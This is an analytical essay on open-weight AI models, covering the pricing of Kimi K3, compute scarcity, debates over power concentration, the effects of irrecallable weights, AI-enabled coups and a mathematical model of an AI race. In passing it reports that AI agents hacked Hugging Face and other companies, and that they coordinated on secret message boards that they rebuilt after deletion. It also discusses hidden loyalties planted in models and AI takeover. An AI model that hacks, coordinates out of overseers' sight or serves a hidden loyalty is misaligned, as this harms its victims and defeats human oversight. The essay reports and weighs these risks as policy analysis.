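Hosts have done little to undercut Moonshot's standard price for K3, and compete more by offering faster answers or discounts for waiting. When K3's weights came out, Willison found seven hosts offering it through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Doubleword's *Kimi K3* lists the same prices for immediate answers, but $1.50 per million input tokens if the customer can wait up to a day. OpenRouter also lists faster versions at $22.50 per million output tokens.

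The reason is unclear. Moonshot's agreements with large hosts might discourage discounts, but their terms aren't public. The standard price may also be close to the current cost of compute, though Doubleword's discount suggests that a host can charge somewhat less, at least when it has idle machines.

Compute did not get cheaper in the way many people had expected. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026. CoreWeave's price for four GB200 processors rose from $42.00 an hour on an older price list to $55.08 on a later one. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median rent for the newest generation of processors rose from $2.12 per processor-hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The second comparison is less reliable because the mix of suppliers and processors changed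 over that period. If competition lowers the price of a model to the cost of compute, a shortage of compute raises that price again, and the owners of the hardware receive the increase.

K3 is still much cheaper than its closed competitors, as open-weight models generally are. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) reports that two papers from 2025, by Demirer and colleagues and by Nagle and Yue, found that open-weight models cost 70 to 90% less than closed models of equivalent ability. Demirer and colleagues also found that the shares of open and closed models in one marketplace moved with their relative prices and abilities, which suggests that at least some customers switch.

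### How long a closed lead lasts

A closed developer can charge a premium for as long as no open-weight model matches its best one. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at four months in 2026, which would give the developer only a short time to charge it. But if the developer keeps improving its model, customers who always want the best will keep paying the premium.

The lag also depends on the task. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3 scored 91.2 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, and Fable 5 scored 88.0. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, K3 scored 58.3 and Fable 66.1. Moonshot chose the tests and ran many of them itself. On one long programming test that K3 won, Fable's safeguards diverted 35% of the tasks to a fallback. Moonshot acknowledged that this may have lowered Fable's score. The British and American institutes, which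 do not sell models, gave K3 a low rating for cyber skills. A customer who needs those skills may have no substitute for a closed model even when the average lag is short.

### Usage, revenue and the bond market

Open-weight models have a much larger share of usage than of revenue. Chinese laboratories, most of which publish their weights, lead in usage on OpenRouter. Yet Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026 was $47 billion, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*. That was more than 200 times Moonshot's. Moonshot's revenue understates spending on its models because other hosts sell them too, but those hosts' sales would have to be very large to close the gap.

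By August, Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. Cheap open-weight models did not stop this growth, though most of it came before Moonshot released K3's weights. They may have kept Anthropic's prices lower than they would otherwise have been, but revenue alone isn't enough to establish that.

Björkegren measured how interest rates on American government bonds moved around 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open-weight and 24 closed. He tracked rates from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after, and used a regression to separate the effects of releases that fell close together. Rates on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The difference of 0.27 to 0.30 points was statistically significant at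 the 1% level, although the rise around open releases was less certain on its own.

One possible reason is that published weights let many more companies invest in AI, and their extra borrowing pushes up interest rates. Another is that investors expect the gains to go to different people. Björkegren didn't find that the models' performance, their distance from the frontier or the nationality of the open-weight developers could explain the pattern. But he can't rule out that open and closed releases coincided with different economic news.

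Share prices would be a more direct test of market power. If investors thought that open weights threatened the large technology companies, those companies' shares should fall when a new open-weight model comes out. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did fall around open releases relative to closed ones. Many of these differences were not statistically significant, however, and across the full sample those for Google and Amazon became slightly positive. So the study doesn't establish that investors expect open weights to cost the largest companies their profits. (Björkegren is an advising fellow of Microsoft's AI Economy Institute.)

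### Does power move to the owners of compute?

In August 2026 Dario Amodei argued that AI concentrates power regardless of how governments regulate it. He was replying to the investor Gavin Baker, who had said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point." An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense." David Sacks later pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly addressed the claim.

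Amodei wrote that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power", mainly because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers train them with more compute and data. If this pattern holds, whoever can afford the most compute tends to have the best model. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts this tendency with the computer industry of the 1970s, when machines were becoming smaller and more widely distributed.

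Amodei accepts that open weights help "some", but objects that they shift power to those with the most compute, whom he identifies as roughly the frontier developers and perhaps the hardware suppliers. If two companies have the same published model and one has a thousand times as many processors, that company can serve about a thousand times as many customers, or set a thousand times as many copies of the model to work on its own research.

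He also argued that regulation does not have to protect large companies. He wrote that California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and that stricter tests for frontier models would slow the leaders while letting others catch up. He compared good institutions to courts, which can protect vulnerable people better than a mob would.

Sacks replied that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait for approval and that China would not adopt the same rules. In his view, Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while his own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Baker declared the debate over because nearly every major company except Anthropic had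 signed the letter supporting open models. TechFeed places Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, in the same camp, which holds that concentration is the danger, that spreading the technology protects against it, and that regulation would help Anthropic by keeping competitors out.

These replies mostly concern regulation and don't address the point about compute. Baker's argument may support Amodei, because several of the letter's most prominent signatories sell chips or rent out data centres. The warning about regulation could still be right. Kahn, who sides with Amodei on this, concedes that large companies can more easily comply with rules and lobby over them, but notes that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. Regulation and the cost of compute could both concentrate the industry.

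However, Amodei's description of who gains is too narrow. Running K3 takes a few machines, which a university or a medium-sized company can rent, and several of the companies that host it are neither frontier developers nor chipmakers. They can get enough compute to run the model without having the most. His argument is stronger for training the next model or running millions of copies of the current one, where openness cannot make up for a shortage of processors.

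### Can openness entrench large companies?

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker went further than Amodei in their 2023 paper *Open (For Business)*, arguing that openness can increase the power of large technology companies. Whittaker has a personal interest in the issue as president of Signal, a non-profit messaging service that competes with Meta's WhatsApp.

The three accept that some open models let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend them. But building and running AI at scale also takes compute, data, human labour and software tools, and a few companies dominate their supply. These companies can benefit from what they give away. If outside programmers build on a company's free tools, the company can absorb their improvements and hire people who already know its systems. Users who want to run the results at scale rent its data centres. The company can also invoke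 the good reputation of open-source software when arguing against regulation.

Much of this fits the events of 2026. Willison reports that Microsoft, which rents out computing power, "shepherded" the July letter against restrictions on open weights. The shortage of processors also left their owners in a strong position while open-weight models were improving. These critics of the industry and the head of one of its largest closed developers largely agree about compute.

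The argument that giant companies use openness to their own advantage fits Moonshot less well than it fit Meta, whose Llama was the best-known open model in 2023. Moonshot is much smaller, although Alibaba and Tencent are among its investors, and its licence is designed to make large cloud companies pay.

Outsiders improved Moonshot's K3 for free. Moonshot published code for one of the model's main calculations, and an independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, made it faster on Nvidia's H100s. The vLLM team tested his changes within a day and built them into its own software. Work like this benefits Moonshot and Nvidia because it makes the model cheaper to run on Nvidia's hardware. But any small host can use the same code, which it couldn't do if a closed developer had kept the improvement to itself. A small host saves as much per token as a large one, though the large host has far more tokens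 to sell.

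## Does wide access protect people against the abuse of power?

Many supporters also hope that open weights will protect people's freedom. They argue that if ordinary people can use AI as capable as any that a government or large company has, nobody can easily use AI to dominate them. Mark Zuckerberg set out this view at length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he published on 10 August 2026. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he worries more about centralisation than about any specific risk that other people discuss.

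### The superintelligent lawyer

Zuckerberg uses "superintelligence" to mean AI with abilities beyond those of humans, and he expects people to be using it within a few years. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, even when in the wrong. He thinks trials would be fairer than they are now if everyone had such a lawyer, because today one side often has more skill and money behind it.

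He applies the same reasoning to AI in general, in roughly these steps:

1. People want different things, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, and neither could a small group that controlled one.
2. Anyone who alone has a far more capable AI can get their way against other people, whether or not they are in the right.
3. If everyone has that AI, nobody has this advantage.
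4. People with competing interests will then hold one another in check, and will also check companies and governments.
5. Developers should therefore distribute superintelligence widely instead of restricting it to a few institutions.

Even some of his critics share the fear behind the first two steps. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, calls the concentration of AI power "terrifying" but rejects Zuckerberg's remedy. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), neither concentration nor wide access is automatically safe, and the result depends on things like accountability and whether people can contest decisions.

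Wide access can also come without open weights. Zuckerberg mostly promises a service in which Meta would run personal AI agents for billions of people. People who rely on these agents would not have the independence that comes from downloading a model. He also said that Meta would resume publishing some open models. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that Meta released one the same day, Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer.

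The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, made a similar objection. According to Shimabukuro (2026), who wrote with the help of Anthropic's Claude, Goertzel agreed with Zuckerberg's goal but said that a balance of power among a system's users is different from a balance of power over the system itself. Daly makes the same point in *The Future is for Everyone*, a blog post with the same title as the essay, arguing that giving everyone access to a system does not distribute power over it.

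Open weights only partly resolve this objection. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that campaigns against Meta's business model, agrees with Zuckerberg that people need open AI to defend themselves, for example against attacks on voting systems. But its senior policy counsel, Matt Lane, says that if everyone who uses AI runs a system designed by Meta, "then we will have lost", even if the system is fully open source. He suspects that Meta wants to copy Google's approach to Android, in which Google won the market with free software and then added parts that it controls.

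Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, points out that the policies in the essay closely match Meta's commercial interests. For example, legal protection for distillation would let Meta train its models on the outputs of better ones. This is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

### Equal models and unequal compute

Amodei's objection that open weights leave the advantage with whoever has the most compute applies to citizens as well as companies. Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers University, makes this argument about democracy in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*. She notes that a handful of companies reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, and that under Zuckerberg's plan they would decide who gets to use it and for what. She thinks AI users' freedom may require regulating the companies that own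 the hardware, for example by requiring them to serve all customers on equal terms.

Zuckerberg accepts that compute will always be scarce. He proposes a free version for everyone and an auction for people who want more, which he says would direct capacity to whatever people "collectively find most valuable". Daly objects that an auction measures what people are willing to pay, which depends on how much money they have. If a tenant bids $5 for extra help with an eviction case and the landlord bids $500, the landlord gets the compute, even if the tenant has much more to lose.

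How much this matters depends on the contest. The landlord's AI lawyer could search more precedents and rehearse more arguments than the tenant's. But the judge hears both sides and will read only so many pages, and further searching adds little once both lawyers have found the best arguments. The tenant probably gains more from AI than the landlord does, because the tenant might otherwise have had no lawyer at all. Zuckerberg's example is therefore fairly sound, partly because a court limits what the richer side can do with its advantage and can enforce a judgment against it.

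When two people use the same AI model to try to break into a computer system, the one who can afford more attempts is more likely to succeed. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. A person who can afford one attempt will almost certainly fail, while a person who can afford 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Unequal compute can also make the models unequal. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), AI already appears to speed up research into better algorithms, so a state with more compute could improve its AI faster than others. A gap would then open even if everyone began with the same model. The paper is about the balance between states, but a company with a very large data centre has the same advantage over its customers.

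Zuckerberg's own proposals for security depend on unequal access to AI. In Meta's essay he says police, armies and other defenders should always have more compute than criminals, and sometimes better models. He also wants developers to give the government copies of new models before training has finished, so that it can find and fix weaknesses in important systems. These advantages would help an honest government catch hackers, but they would also help one that had turned against its citizens. Zuckerberg offers one protection against this, a private mode in which not even Meta could read what people tell their agents. But that wouldn't stop a government from using better AI to analyse camera footage or tax records it already holds.

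### Can defence keep up with attack?

Zuckerberg says that if everyone had superintelligent help with cybersecurity, every system would become more secure. There is a reasonable case for this, since a program's owners can use a model to look for flaws before attackers do, and every user can then install the fix. Like the signatories of the July letter, Zuckerberg expects openness to help people find flaws, and he cites Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model after the July attack. In the long run, he expects AI to make most code verifiably secure, which would leave attackers far fewer flaws to find.

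In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add that open weights make defenders less dependent on a few closed providers. They work at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models and so has an interest in open release.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, is less optimistic. An attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to guard against every possible route. AI tools still make mistakes, and an attacker can just try again, but a power company can't let an unreliable tool rewrite its control software. Zhang cites early polling in which experts tended to think attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term.

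The speed of repair matters too. Suppose a hospital and a criminal use the same model and find the same flaw in a scanner on the same day. The criminal can exploit the flaw that evening, while the hospital may have to wait weeks for the manufacturer to write and test a fix. Equal access to AI doesn't remove this delay. Zuckerberg's plan to give the government early copies of new models would help by giving defenders a head start, but it would also mean that some people get access before everyone else.

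The human body cannot be patched like software, which supports Amodei's point that defence is much slower in biology. Zuckerberg calls for humility about biological risk because there are few precedents. He notes that people have been able for decades to make harmful compounds but have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would rather regulate dangerous materials than knowledge, and would speed up the approval of new treatments. He would change the strategy if harmful cases began to appear.

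Newton objects that adjusting after the first cases of harm is no answer to a harm that people cannot learn from in time, such as an engineered pandemic. The strategy works if the first cases are small. It also assumes that developers can still make changes after publishing a model.

According to Zhang, OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss for resistance to tampering before releasing it in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the larger version scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model. The best open and closed models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, but rival open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same, so the addition may have been small. The test also measured only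 knowledge, and a real attacker would need materials, equipment and laboratory skill too.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, and anyone who has the file can make perfect copies and pass them on. If the developer later finds a dangerous capability, it can take the model off Hugging Face, change the licence or publish a safer version, but none of this affects copies on other people's machines, and the developer doesn't know who has them. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't withdraw them afterwards. A company that runs a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas users of an open-weight model have to choose to install the fix.

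Copying also makes the loss of safeguards harder to contain. Tse and colleagues note that someone who removes a model's safeguards by fine-tuning can share the modified model, so others can use it without doing the fine-tuning themselves.

Tse and colleagues think that for the largest models this risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because adapting and running such models takes a lot of compute and expertise. This is more reassuring about lone criminals than about the abuse of power, because the best-resourced actors include governments.

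Errors of judgement are more serious when a model's release cannot be undone. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction. Because Opus 4.6 is a closed model, Anthropic could still restrict or withdraw it if new evidence showed that it was dangerous.

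Open weights are useful against an oppressive government because copies can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. A president who wanted to silence journalists could order a domestic company to close their accounts, and the company might obey, but the president could not delete a model that the journalists had already copied to a server abroad. Criminals can keep their copies too, and nobody has found a way to recall those while leaving the journalists' copies permanent.

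### Do competing systems check one another?

Zuckerberg compares a world of many AI agents to a democracy, in which people and institutions with competing interests hold one another back. He would also like there to be several leading laboratories whose models have different values. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for laboratories to keep their powerful models for themselves, because no other system could then hold theirs in check.

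Competition of this kind mainly protects the people who take part in it. Futurism reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, replied to an earlier letter by Zuckerberg in 2025, arguing that business owners with a personal superintelligence would choose to automate other people's work if they could. The workers would have the same AI, but they would not own the business. Agents might also cooperate. If two landlords each asked an agent to maximise their income, the agents might find that both landlords would earn more by raising rents together.

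A large number of agents may not provide many independent checks. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications use the same few open models, they inherit the same flaws and may fail together. The many agents that attacked Hugging Face in July helped one another. Platformer reports that they set up secret message boards to coordinate their hacking, and set them up again after OpenAI deleted them. Agents from rival companies might behave differently, since these all came from one company and were working on similar tasks, but the incident shows that having many agents is not enough to ensure that they check one another.

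Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, doubts that anyone could control such systems. He told the Associated Press that AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies on at least three occasions. Zuckerberg argues that billions of people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so if they do adopt them, developers must have solved alignment with people's interests. This inference is weak because people can learn from daily use whether an agent books the right flight or drafts a good letter, but they learn little about what it would do in a rare situation with much higher stakes, or whether it treats other people fairly.

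The comparison with democracy also leaves out formal limits on power. According to an essay in Tech Policy Press, Zuckerberg mistakes the absence of a single centre of control for real democracy. Democracies rely on rivalry between parties and between companies, but also on courts whose rulings the losing side must obey and elections that can remove a government. Zuckerberg has taken one step towards such limits by giving Meta's board the power to approve safety criteria for new models and to review whether each release meets them. But he acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, so it is unclear how far the board could resist him.

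Zuckerberg concedes that the balance might fail if AI systems learn to improve themselves (recursive self-improvement). He says one system might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute.

An AI system that used compute much more efficiently than everyone else could match the rest of the world with a small fraction of the total. Suppose it has 2% of the world's compute and gets 100 times as much from each unit as everyone else does. Its effective compute is then 2 × 100 = 200, against 98 for the rest of the world. Just under 1% would be enough to match everyone else. This assumes that nobody else gets the improvement, but earlier advances in AI have often spread within months. A few months might still be enough for the system to make the next improvement.

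Zuckerberg hopes several laboratories will reach this point at about the same time. He also wants Meta and others to build so much compute that they can devote a large amount to self-improvement and still commit most of it to people's own goals. But in the example above, people direct 98% of the compute and are still outweighed. His plan works only if laboratories also pass the improvements on to users promptly, and a laboratory that wanted an advantage would have good reason to withhold them. Publishing the weights of the improved system would spread the gains. Zuckerberg promises to publish some of Meta's models but does not commit to publishing that one.

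### When rulers no longer need soldiers and officials

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published research on AI-enabled coups, in which a small group seizes control of a state without needing the soldiers and officials who could once have stopped it by refusing to help.

The process might begin when an army or a ministry replaces some of its staff with AI because the AI is cheaper or faster. As the AI improves, it takes over more of the work. People can refuse an order because they think it is illegal or because they don't want to fire on their neighbours, but an AI system may carry it out unless someone has designed it to refuse. Eventually the few people who control the systems can do what used to take thousands of willing helpers.

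Davidson thinks this could also weaken democracy more gradually. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that the Industrial Revolution helped democracy emerge because an educated and free population gave countries an advantage. If AI does most of the work, a country could stay competitive without such a population, and its rulers would have less reason to keep people free and healthy.

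Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three main dangers, and open weights would affect each of them differently.

One risk is that a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Open weights help most with this risk, because judges, journalists and opposition parties could use a capable model to analyse documents or protect their own networks, and the group could not cut them off. They would still have an older model and less compute than the group.

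Another danger is a secret loyalty, where a developer or a single employee might train a model to serve them and hide this from everyone else, including an army that later buys it. Tse and colleagues say that open weights let outside researchers check whether a model behaves as its developer claims. But the researchers might miss a well-hidden loyalty, and the army might use a version whose weights were never published.

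The last is open loyalty to one person, such as a president who has the army's AI systems built to obey the president rather than the law. Open weights offer little protection here. A citizen who can run Kimi K3 on a rented server still can't control the government's drones or make them refuse an order. Open weights could even help the president. A company that runs a closed model might refuse to supply it for this, but the president would need no one's permission to train a downloaded model to obey. But the president might also force the company to cooperate, or the company's own executives might be the ones seizing power.

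Several of the remedies the three researchers propose have little to do with publication. They want developers and governments to build AI systems that refuse to assist a coup, check the systems for hidden loyalties, and ensure that no single person or small group controls the most powerful ones. Security matters too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which draws on their work, warns that a successful cyberattack on an automated army would give the attacker control of it, not just disable it.

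No government has yet replaced most of its soldiers and officials with AI, so all this remains a forecast. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, anyone who expects concentrated power to lead to permanent disempowerment has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. The research on coups offers an explanation, but whether it proves right depends largely on whether governments keep humans in positions where refusing orders would still have an effect.

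### What the lag means for safety and power

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and this lag affects both the danger from open models and the protection they offer. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander considered the danger that AI itself might take over. He put the lag at about six months, somewhat more than Epoch AI's average of four. He argued that if closed models were aligned and open ones were dangerous, the closed models would have six months to warn people and help them prepare, and would still be more capable after that.

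Alexander says nobody yet knows how to align AI, so closed models might be dangerous too. In that case, the lag between closed and open models would give people little protection, because the threat would come from the more capable closed systems. According to *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, people should worry more about AI seizing power from inside influential institutions than about open models spreading across the internet by themselves. The post's ideal lag is a year or two, which was the actual lag when it was published, but by 2026 the lag was much shorter.

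A lag in months is also hard to interpret without knowing how fast AI is improving. Suppose open models always trail the best closed model by four months. If capability doubles every four months, the closed model is twice as capable. If it doubles every month, the closed model is four doublings ahead, or 16 times as capable. In general, the ratio is 2^(lag / doubling time).

| Capability doubles every | Ratio with a four-month lag | Ratio with a six-month lag |
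|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 2.8 |
| 2 months | 4 | 8 |
| 1 month | 16 | 64 |

This calculation simplifies a great deal. Capability has no single unit, and a model that can handle tasks 16 times as long does not make its owner 16 times as powerful. Open models may be close behind at searching the web and far behind at hacking. The lag could also grow if closed developers use their best models to speed up their own research, or shrink if distillation gets easier. A developer can use a model privately before anyone outside can test it, so the gap between the public and the developer's own staff may be larger than the table shows. The calculation also leaves out compute, which would add to the advantage of whoever has more of it.

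In Alexander's scenario, a large gap in capability would help trustworthy closed models contain dangerous open ones, but citizens relying on open models would be less able to resist a government or company that had the closed ones. Faster progress could widen this gap even if the lag in months stayed the same, making open weights safer but less useful as a check on power.

Alexander is more worried about people misusing open models than about the models taking over, but he still doesn't support an immediate ban. He expects governments to ignore a threat until something goes wrong and then to react very strongly. He thinks that if criminals used open models to cause billions of dollars of damage, governments would ban such models long before the internet collapsed. Bioterrorism frightens him more, but most bioterrorists have been bad at it, and in the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia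 lists, the median number of deaths is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, and the first deaths to be enough to provoke a ban.

The best objection to this, which he acknowledges, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack between the small increase in effectiveness and the enormous one. Going from 2 times to 1,000 times takes about nine doublings. If effectiveness doubled every four months, governments would have about three years in which a small attack could alert them. If it doubled every month, they would have nine months. A ban at that point could stop the next release, but people would still have every model already published.

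## Would dominance by one nation make the world safer or more dangerous?

A lead in AI gives its holder time to test new systems and a better chance of containing dangerous ones. Alexander applied this reasoning to closed models, and supporters of American dominance apply it to the United States. But unlike a laboratory, a country that expects to lose a race can attack the winner, so pursuing a lead may be dangerous even if the lead may be worth having.

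### The case for a lead

Dario Amodei has made perhaps the fullest case for dominance by a coalition of democracies. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that the coalition should secure its own supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He hoped even its strongest opponents would eventually prefer this bargain to fighting.

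Supporters of dominance by a democracy fear that an authoritarian government might gain permanent military superiority. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes racing, but it reports that some analysts expect advanced AI to find an enemy's missile submarines or make a leak-proof missile defence possible. Either would leave the enemy unable to retaliate. A dictatorship with this advantage could use similar systems to watch its own citizens, and neither foreign armies nor domestic opponents could easily remove its rulers. A democracy in the same position would still have elections and courts, so supporters argue that if some country is going to have such power, it should be a democracy.

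American officials make much the same argument. In a statement at the front of the July 2025 AI Action Plan, President Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further and recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

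A lead could also give a country more time to make AI safe. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. Without the buffer, a less careful country might overtake one that stopped to test its systems. But he also lists democratic governments and AI companies among those that might misuse AI to seize power, and he would forbid governments to use it for mass surveillance of their own citizens.

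Supporters also doubt that an agreement with China could replace a lead in AI. Inspectors can count missiles and planes, but Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that AI is much harder to count and that tests of what it can do are often wrong. A country that slowed down under an agreement might not know whether its rival had done the same.

The argument about time holds only if the leader uses the buffer. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government that avoids safeguards to protect its lead gets none of the extra safety Amodei hopes for. The buffer also requires a law or an agreement that slows all the leading companies together, because otherwise each still has to worry about the others.

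### The case against it

Himanshu Tyagi rejects the aim of dominance itself, whichever country pursues it. He is a professor at the Indian Institute of Science and a co-founder of Sentient, an AI company worth $1.2 billion, according to Abrar, in *Sentient cofounder calls for viable and decentralised open-source AI*. Sentient promotes open-source AI, so it would gain if governments and customers took his advice. He set out his views in TechRadar's *AI belongs to humanity, not superpowers* and, at greater length, in *If America “Wins” the AI Race, the World Loses*. Combined with the arguments of other critics, the case runs roughly as follows:

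1. AI depends on people, machines and data from many countries.
2. A country that wants to control AI has to restrict other countries' access to it, which leaves smaller countries dependent on that country or on its main rival.
3. If the rival believes that losing would be permanent, it will speed up, steal the technology or try to stop the leader by force.
4. Countries in a hurry take less care, and a disaster could harm everyone, including the winner.
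5. A country that won and kept control of its AI could use it to spy on or coerce others, who would have no effective check on it.
6. Countries should therefore develop and govern AI together.

Tyagi has good evidence for the first premise. He writes that nearly 70% of the leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures over 90% of those chips, and Japan supplies critical materials. He also says that tariffs raise the cost of building American data centres by 15 to 20%. These facts make it hard for the United States to dominate alone. But the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan are all American partners, which helps to explain why Amodei thinks a coalition could do it.

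Grace Werner argued for the third premise in August 2024, when China was about a year behind. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, she wrote that American laboratories wanted support from Washington and so described AI as a contest that one side would win for good. Chinese leaders could hear this too, and if they believed it, they might invest heavily to catch up, steal model weights or disrupt chip production, perhaps by taking Taiwan. Each of these would give Americans another reason to hurry.

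Werner doesn't want China to reach parity, and she believes AI is too powerful to let a rival have the advantage. So someone can accept the warnings about racing without accepting Tyagi's conclusion. Tyagi calls for "digital internationalism", meaning shared tools, standards and responsibility, but says little about what would happen if a powerful government broke the rules. Several equal countries could also race one another. His claim that open-source AI will win "regardless of what any government decides" creates another problem for his argument, because if it were true, a bid for dominance would fail.

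Rendall and colleagues concentrate on the third and fourth premises. They point out that at most one country can win a race and that it may not be the United States. Racing also raises the chance of war, because commanders may hand decisions to machines to save time and because each country may misjudge the other's strength. People could also lose control of a superintelligent system, and then it would hardly matter which country had built it. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could create the opponent the United States is trying to beat, but if China is set on racing, American restraint would give away some of the lead.

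### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models the trade-off between speed and safety mathematically. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

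The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is enmity. When enmity is 0, teams don't care who wins. When it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone else's capability. Call the leader's advantage over the second team Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Its AI then works with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*. The second team therefore holds back as long as

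*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake it. Its safety level is min(1, Δ/*e*), which is its lead (Δ) divided by enmity (*e*), capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team's payoff is then about 0.2 whether it wins with safety just under 0.2 or holds back and gets 0.4 × 0.5. The leader would like to be more careful, but if it raised its safety to 0.5, the second team would race, because it could win with safety of almost 0.3 and would get only 0.25 by holding back.

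These numbers aren't forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also assumes that there is only one winner, that careful work is always slower, and that no team attacks another. It is still useful because it puts Amodei's argument for a larger lead and his critics' warning about enmity into the same formula. A bid for dominance makes the leader more careful only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

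### How open release changes the race

Open release can narrow the lead, because the second team can start from the leader's published weights instead of its own weaker model. Werner noted in 2024 that Meta's releases gave Chinese developers a foundation to build on. But Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology among the ways to build trust, so it might also reduce enmity. Both effects are easy to put into the formula:

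| Case | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Open release halves the lead | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Open release halves the lead and enmity | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A bid for dominance raises the lead by half and doubles enmity | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| A very large lead without extra enmity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

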